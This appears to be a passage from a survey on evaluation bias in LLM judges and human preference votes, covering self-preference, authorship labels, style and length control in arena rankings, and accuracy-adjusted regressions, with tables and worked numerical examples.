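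Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested how often judges are right to choose their own answers, using maths, general-knowledge and coding tasks with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. When only one answer in a pair was correct and the judge chose its own, Qwen2.5 72B was right 97% of the time in maths and Llama 3.3 70B 95%. On the other two tasks, both models were right between 81% and 89% of the time.

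However, when Qwen2.5 72B's own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% in general knowledge. A judge can be right in most of the cases where it chooses itself and still choose most of its own wrong answers, because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's in 1,000 pairs, each with one correct answer. Its own answer is correct in 960 pairs, and it chooses 950 of those. In the other 40, it chooses its own wrong answer 34 times. It has then chosen itself 984 times and been right in 97% of those cases, but it has also chosen itself in 85% of the pairs where it was wrong.

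A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, in which case it might choose anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If s(a, r) is the probability that the judge chooses answer a over the better answer r, the excess due to authorship is

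s(own wrong answer, r) − s(another model's wrong answer, r).

Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared with this control, but the remainder varied greatly:

| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 21.4% | −3.8 |
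| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY | 35.3% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY | 33.5% | −7.6 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The first row uses only the 20 maths problems that Qwen2.5 72B got wrong, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The last row uses one of Panickssery and colleagues' two sets of articles. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own worse summaries than other models' worse summaries, which seems to contradict their finding. But the other summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better than GPT-4's. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that two answers can both lose to the same rival without being equally good.

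The control also helps test whether agreement with an answer's conclusion explains the excess. The results were similar, though less precise, when the comparison was limited to wrong answers that reached the same conclusion as the judge's, so agreement probably isn't the only cause.

Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict may reduce self-preference less than it first seemed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with the control in place, and several Qwen models showed more self-preference when they reasoned first.

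### Gold judgments and a common style

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the combined verdicts of a panel of three other models, which it calls gold judgments. The paper's measure of self-preference, the DBG score, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives the same answers.

A judge can seem to favor its own answers when compared with another judge but not when compared with the panel. Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, while Llama gave Qwen's answers a win rate of only 50.0%. The panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points. The panel is only a rough standard, since it agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 pairs, although the overall win rates were close (66% and 63%).

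To test the role of style, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same attractive or humorous style. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this test.

| Judge | Common style | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

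Self-preference fell in all four cases but didn't disappear, and some of what remains may come from differences in content. The check on the rewrites was fairly weak because it compared numerical representations of whole answers, which might barely change when a single fact does.

Two differences in design help reconcile these results with Mahbub and Feng's. Here DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in a new style, whereas Mahbub and Feng's judges rewrote only the rival's answer, in their own style. The questions here were also open-ended, so the answers seldom differed as sharply as two options on a multiple-choice test.

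Other controls also give mixed results. *PRIMEAPE* measured how much more each judge favoured a related model than human voters did, then compared this excess with that of six control judges. Most related pairs still showed some self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other answer. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models resist program-verified corrections to their own drafts. It found no such resistance in four models, but couldn't rule out effects smaller than 13 points.

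### Telling the judge who wrote it

Another way to study recognition is to tell the judge who the author is, truthfully or falsely. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, did this with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To remove differences in writing style, they had each model pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences instead of writing its own. The judges rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

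The selections still differed enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After controlling for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, Chae and colleagues estimated self-preference at 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Including those two judges raised the estimate to 0.18. An analysis of all ten judges that let self-preference vary between them found no significant average effect.

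In the second experiment, a label described each selection as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Chae and colleagues crossed the label with the true source, using selections that the judge had scored similarly without labels. The average scores were:

| True source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

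Labelling work as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points relative to work labelled otherwise, while the true source had almost no effect. Six judges scored work labelled as their own higher than they had without labels, and scored the rest lower. For Claude Opus 4.7 only the increase was clear, and for GPT-5.5 only the decrease.

Labelling a proposal as the judge's own also affected scores in a repeat with 90 research proposals, all rewritten in a common style. The label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Panickssery and colleagues found a similar effect of false labels in 2024, though only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and on only one of their two sets of articles.

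Labelling a text with its author can change a judge's verdict, but this does not show that judges infer authorship from unlabelled text. The effect matters directly when a model reviews its own draft and the prompt includes the author's identity. Removing the label is much easier than disguising the writing style.

### Separating a model's own taste from a shared one

When the same models both write and judge, the results form a table whose diagonal holds each judge's verdicts on its own text. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used such tables to separate self-preference from a general liking for AI writing. The data came from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025), in which five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each of these descriptions and one written by a person.

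Let yᵢⱼ be the share of trials in which selector j chose the text of generator i over the human text. The model is

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ.

- μ is the overall average.
- aᵢ is how attractive generator i's text is to every selector.
- bⱼ is how much selector j likes model-written text in general.
- γ is the extra preference for a selector's own text. The bracket equals 1 when the generator and selector are the same model and 0 otherwise.
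- eᵢⱼ is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

Suppose there were only two models, A and B:

| Text | Selector A | Selector B |
|---|---|---|
| Written by A | 90% | 80% |
| Written by B | 70% | 60% |

Selector A chooses its own text 90% of the time, but self-preference isn't needed to explain this, because B also often chooses A's text and A often chooses model-written text in general. In a complete table, γ is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells. Here both averages are 75%, so γ is zero. If each selector had chosen its own text 5 points more often, γ would be 5 points.

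These are the results for the real data, where 0.01 is one percentage point:

| Descriptions | Own text | Other models' text | γ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| Pooled (21,828 trials) | – | – | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

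To check how easily chance could produce the pooled result, Žatuchin shuffled which selector counted as each generator's own model. Of the 120 possible arrangements, 17 gave a γ at least as large as the observed one.

The models' shared preference was far larger. All five selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones, 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. This would fit the perplexity account if models find one another's prose more predictable than human prose, but the experiment didn't measure perplexity.

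#### What the experiment could have missed

The pooled test had a 97% chance of detecting a self-preference of 5 percentage points and an 80% chance of detecting 3.4 points. It could easily have missed a smaller preference. For films alone, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a self-preference of 8.5 points.

Adding more trials with the same five models would not help much, because some of the variation between cells doesn't shrink with more trials. With 200 trials per cell, one table of five models has a 66% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Using 3,000 trials per cell raises that chance to 85%, while keeping 200 trials and using eight models raises it to 86%.

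The cells varied about four times as much as chance differences between individual trials would predict, so it is also misleading to treat every trial as independent evidence. A regression that did so showed a highly significant self-preference (z = 3.9), but it greatly overstated the certainty of that result.

The order of the descriptions affected individual cells too. Position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts on its own product descriptions, compared with 26% for other models' descriptions, which pulled its preference for its own text towards 50%. But across the four rows with enough data to check, position decided about as many verdicts on a selector's own text as on other text.

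All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, though the analysis uses public data. The task also differs from ordinary judging because the selectors never compared their own text directly with another model's.

Žatuchin applied the same equation to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using a retrieved passage and a model-written one. γ was much larger in this experiment, at +0.148. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question usually contains the answer the model would give anyway, so a preference for its own text is hard to distinguish from agreement with the text's claims. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, by contrast, the human and model descriptions drew on the same facts.

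The equation can also include a term for models from the same family. The pooled estimate for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was slightly negative, but one pair of models is too little evidence to show whether judges generally favour their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) crossed four families of open models, with no judge scoring its own output. Judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, so replacing a judge with another model from the same family as the model under test may not make the comparison neutral.

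## When presentation is a bias and when it is evidence of quality

If answers with numbered steps win more votes than answers without them, a leaderboard can correct for the difference, but whether the correction is appropriate depends on why the numbered answers win.

### Three explanations for the same votes

Voters comparing answers about how to change a tyre may see a tidy numbered list, assume that the answer is good and choose it, even if they would change the tyre just as well with a plain paragraph.

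Numbered steps may also accompany a quality the researcher hasn't measured. A model that can produce the correct procedure may tend to write it as steps, while a model that can't writes something vague. In that case, voters choose the numbered answers because they are correct, and would choose them without the numbers too.

Numbered steps may improve an answer about changing a tire, because the reader can look away to loosen a nut and then find the right place again.

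Suppose a researcher removes the numbers, keeps every claim, and also watches people try to follow each version:

| Why numbered answers win | Votes after removing the numbers | People's success with the tyre | What style control removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers sway voters | Fall | No change | A bias |
| The numbers accompany correct answers | No change | No change | Credit for correctness |
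| The numbers help readers | Fall | Falls | Credit for usefulness |

If the votes fall, the numbers must have some effect of their own. To tell whether that effect is a bias or a benefit, the researcher needs to measure something other than preference, such as how well people understood the answer.

Voters who know nothing about tyres may also use the numbers as a clue to competence. Even if that clue is usually right, removing the numbers would then lose the answer votes, just as it would if voters had a bias towards numbering. Numbering is no longer a reliable clue once developers train weak models to number everything.

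These explanations can all be partly true, and a style coefficient combines their effects. Zilinskas and colleagues concluded that they couldn't separate bias from quality using the French arena votes. Models that used more formatting had higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60, or 0.46 after style control), but this could mean that better models format more or that formatting wins votes. Bold text was more strongly associated with winning among low-rated models (+20.3%) than among top-rated ones (+13.5%). Because the ratings come from the same votes, this difference doesn't establish that formatting matters more when the content is weak.

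### A complete answer that looks merely long

Style control can penalise a model for being thorough. Suppose people ask three models what to do about a lost passport. Model B always gives two useful steps in 40 words. Model A does the same half the time, and otherwise gives four useful steps in 80 words. Model C also writes 80 words half the time, but only by padding the same two steps. Voters care about useful steps and nothing else. A and C each face B in 1,000 votes:

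| Contest | Wins at equal length | Wins when twice as long | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 250 of 500 (50%) | 365 of 500 (73%) | 61.5% |
| C against B | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 50% |

The raw results are right, because A is the best model and the other two are equally good. A single length term added to the Bradley–Terry model has to fit both A's long answers, which did much better than A's short ones, and C's long answers, which did not. The best fit predicts that, at equal length, A would beat B 56% of the time and C would beat B 44% of the time. The control has removed about half of A's lead and put C below B, although no voter marked C down for padding.

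Fitting a separate length term for each model, as AlpacaEval does, would correctly rate C equal to B. But it would also rate A equal to B, because it would attribute A's whole lead to length.

Adding the number of useful steps to the regression would reduce the length coefficient to zero, its correct value. The ranking would still need fixing, because A's strength would now measure its appeal with the number of steps held equal, and A and B tie on that measure. To rank the models fairly, the researcher has to equalize only the lengths and let each model keep the steps it gave. A's predicted win rate is then 61.5% again.

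In real scores, too, rewarding completeness can look like a preference for length. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers against scoring guides, most of which included an official answer. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. But Sonnet averaged 0.875 of full marks and Luna 0.868, even though Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long (about 520 characters against 230).

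Lin's explanation is that the longer answer to a question usually covers more of the points in the guide, so its length indicates completeness. This is plausible, but the equal averages don't prove it, because long answers could have scored slightly higher on most questions and much lower on a few. Padding some of the answers and grading them again would test the explanation more directly.

### Putting accuracy into the regression

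Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, included factual accuracy, a measure of substance, in a model of real votes. The votes came from 128,317 English-language comparisons on Arena between answers from 105 models, collected in mid-2024 and mid-2025. A judge model, GLM 5.2, scored each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The researchers also measured thirteen features: length, ordered lists, unordered lists, headers, bold text, tables, emoji, links, ease of reading, positive and negative tone, and assertive and tentative wording.

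In simplified form, the value of an answer to a voter is

V = Σ tₖxₖ + δ − w · L(s).

- xₖ is the amount of style feature k in the answer, and tₖ is the voter's taste for it.
- δ is the appeal of the model that wrote the answer, apart from everything else in the equation.
- s is the accuracy score, and L(s) is what the answer loses by not scoring 10.
- w is how much the voter cares about accuracy, which averages 1.

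If the voter chooses one of the two answers, the difference between their values determines the chance of each, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Voters can also reject both. The tastes and the weight on accuracy vary from voter to voter, and both also depend on the prompt. These are the results for a voter with average tastes and an average prompt, when two answers are otherwise the same:

| Comparison | First answer wins |
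|---|---|
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer against shorter | 60% |
| With a table against without | 54% |

Accuracy has the largest effect overall, but most of it comes from avoiding bad answers. Between good answers, length can matter more. The coefficients imply that an answer scoring 7 for accuracy would narrowly beat a perfect one (52% to 48%) if it were one standard deviation longer. One standard deviation is probably about a threefold difference in length, since the middle 80% of answers ran from 81 to 1,700 tokens. Bold text, headers and lists had almost no average effect.

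#### What the accuracy score fixes

A regression that gives each model a single strength can't capture how accuracy varies between that model's answers, so without an accuracy score it attributes some of the effect of accuracy to length. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, differences between the models' averages account for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the rest is between answers by the same model. Including the score lets the regression compare long and short answers that are about equally accurate.

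#### What an imperfect judge leaves open

Because the accuracy scores contain errors, controlling for them removes only part of the distortion. Suppose 80% of long answers and 50% of short ones are correct, and users like 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, regardless of length. Users will then like 72% of the long answers and 60% of the short ones, a 12-point gap that comes entirely from accuracy. Controlling for perfect accuracy labels would remove the gap. But if the judge mislabels one answer in five, long answers still lead by 6 points among those labelled correct and by 12 points among those labelled wrong, or about 8 points on average, because a long answer is more likely to be correct than a short one with the same label.

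To check GLM 5.2's scores, Fradkin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score a sample of the answers again. The two judges put 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high). They mostly agreed on the high scores, but Claude gave a middle score to only 46% of the answers that GLM had put in the middle band.

The judges' disagreements had no clear relation to length, tables or emoji, but the two judge models could still share a bias. If both rated long answers as more accurate than they were, the regression would attribute some of the appeal of length to accuracy, and the 60% estimate would be too low.

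The accuracy score also doesn't measure completeness. The judge was told to ignore helpfulness, and 40% of all answers got a perfect score. An answer with two correct steps for replacing a passport could score 10, the same as an answer with four. The 60% therefore still includes whatever voters gain from fuller answers, as well as any preference for length itself.

#### Voters with different tastes

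The average effect of a style feature can match very few users' preferences. Tables help slightly on average, but the model estimates that 42% of users prefer the answer without one. It also estimates that 46% dislike emoji, while only 9% prefer shorter answers.

Another estimate is that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy, but this assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, the model fits equally well if 10% of users mildly prefer inaccurate answers. Some of these apparent preferences may come from errors in the accuracy scores. The analysis also treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so a "taste" may be a temporary preference that changes between one person's votes.

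If the tastes are stable, no single ranking suits everyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of ten models for the average user, but another model was better for 53% of simulated users. Style control doesn't solve this, because it subtracts the same average effect whether a reader likes or dislikes tables.

### Correct or useful?

Whether a preference for a style is a mistake depends on what the evaluator is supposed to judge. If the question is whether a proof is valid, headings should make no difference once the claims and their order are fixed. A judge that accepts the proof only when it has headings is wrong. (The layout has to be separate from the claims, though. In a Python program, changing the indentation can change what the program does.)

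Layout can be a legitimate reason to prefer one answer over another when the evaluator is judging usefulness. A patient who takes four medicines at different times of day may make fewer mistakes with a timetable than with a paragraph containing the same information. The paragraph may be better for someone who uses a screen reader. The evaluator therefore needs to know who will use the answer and how.

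Controlling for a feature also assumes that it is a bias rather than evidence of quality. AlpacaEval's correction treats length as an unwanted mediator, which makes sense if the goal is to know how good a model's answers would be at a fixed length. *MedArena* (2026) compares models by clinicians' preferences and adjusts for length, headers, lists, bold text and whether an answer has citations. The stated purpose is to separate content from "spurious presentation variations". That description may fit bold text, but it fits citations less well, because a clinician can use a citation to check a dose before prescribing it. Unless the citations are only decoration, the adjustment removes credit for something that clinicians need.

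### Can better style make a text clearer?

Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, tested how a language model's edits affect readers. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve passages from 2022 papers on natural language processing, using prompts that researchers had reported using for their own writing, such as "Improve the following". Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 pairs of original and improved passages without being told which was which. Two of them read each pair.

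The readers rated which passage better fit statements such as "I read this text smoothly and fluently". In the table, 0 means no preference and 2 means the strongest possible preference for the improved version.

| Quality | Average preference | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 |

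Readers moderately preferred the improved versions for clarity, but their preference for them on trustworthiness could be due to chance. They preferred the original in a substantial share of pairs, and some consistently found the originals more authentic and trustworthy. In later interviews with five of the readers, most said they had guessed which passages a model had edited, and their attitudes to such writing were generally negative. If their guesses were often right, that dislike may have lowered the ratings of the improved versions.

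These results suggest that a change in style can help readers, but the experiment didn't hold the claims fixed. GPT-3.5 often removed references when it improved a passage, and Miletić and Falk chose the pairs from those that differed most in style and meaning. They also measured how clear the passages seemed rather than how well readers understood them, and a smooth sentence can hide a gap in an argument. Asking readers questions about each passage would show whether the improved versions were easier to understand.

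Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues of 103 studies of teaching materials, with 12,201 participants. It found that headings, emphasis and other signals that pointed out the important material improved how much learners remembered and how well they could apply it. This supports the idea that layout can be part of quality. But designers of teaching materials choose what to emphasise, and a chatbot that puts every third phrase in bold may not direct readers to anything important.

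### Adjusted rankings, raw rankings or both

Rankings influence how developers build models, which is a good reason to adjust them for style. If bold text wins votes, developers can climb the raw ranking by adding it, without making their models more accurate. Style is also easy to change. When Fradkin and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro about a simulated user's tastes, such as a liking for tables or short answers, their model predicted that this user would prefer the resulting answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, and a link raises the model's prediction even if it doesn't work. Someone who plans to set the style with an instruction has little reason to care about a model's default style, and may learn more from a ranking that removes its effect.

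But most people use a chatbot with its default style, so the raw ranking predicts which answers they will prefer as they receive them. It doesn't depend on a researcher's list of features, and it can't take credit away from a model for being thorough, as the regression did with the passport answers. Adjusting for style also hasn't been shown to bring rankings closer to ability. Compar:IA's formatting control, for example, gave no clear improvement in agreement with outside benchmarks.

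Li and colleagues introduced style control to see the effects of style and content separately, which requires rankings with and without the adjustment. Zilinskas and colleagues also recommend publishing both rankings and stating what the adjustment removes. The difference between a model's two positions shows how much its rank depends on the measured features, but not which position is right. In their data, the models that used the most formatting fell the furthest after adjustment (a correlation of −0.98). That would happen whether the formatting misled evaluators or helped them.

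Publishing both rankings seems the best policy until someone runs the necessary experiments, but the site still has to choose which one visitors see first. Compar:IA shows the adjusted one. The choice moves some models a long way in the ranking, but the two rankings predicted different winners in only 5.3% of the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues studied.

### People as the standard for judge models

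Researchers can use human preferences as a baseline for judge models. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for instance, used human skew rates to show that reward models didn't penalise jargon, which most people disliked. But a judge that matches people perfectly also reproduces their mistakes, and the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study barely penalised major factual errors. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French arena, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully, or may judge by length, tone or formatting.

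Choosing experts as evaluators may not solve this. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers evaluate answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels of quality, following instructions about six attributes, including completeness and depth of analysis. When lawyers compared two answers, they chose the higher-level one 66.9% of the time. The higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons.

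To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues kept the better answer in each pair and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer. A weaker answer that had been 300 words shorter than the better one became about 300 words longer than it. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, all based on pairs they had judged before. They had chosen the better answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, but chose it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

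A simple model splits the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

The solution is L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the best answers was associated with length, but the remaining share could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

This is not a measure of length bias, because the longer versions of the weaker answers may have contained more useful analysis, and lawyers who valued it would have been right to change their minds. The model also assumes that the new versions differed from the old ones only in length. Lengthening the weaker answers with repetition alone would have tested the lawyers' preference for length more directly. The size of the length gap didn't seem to matter in the original comparisons. The lawyers chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the gap was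 smallest and 65.7% when it was largest.

Scoring answers against a detailed guide worked less well here than asking people which answer they preferred. When the lawyers used guides written by other legal experts, the answer from the higher level scored better only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Answers from different levels got the same score on about three-quarters of the criteria. The guides may have missed the qualities that the instructions varied, or the lawyers' direct choices may have benefited from the link between quality and length.

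Scoring guides work better when they contain a known answer. In Lin's experiment, removing the criteria but keeping the official answer did not measurably change how well the judges agreed. Removing the official answer as well lowered their reliability from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means every judge gives the same scores. Researchers can therefore score many exam questions without relying on human preference, but legal advice rarely has an official answer. For such tasks, they can at least test human evaluators with the same padded answers and planted errors they use on judge models.
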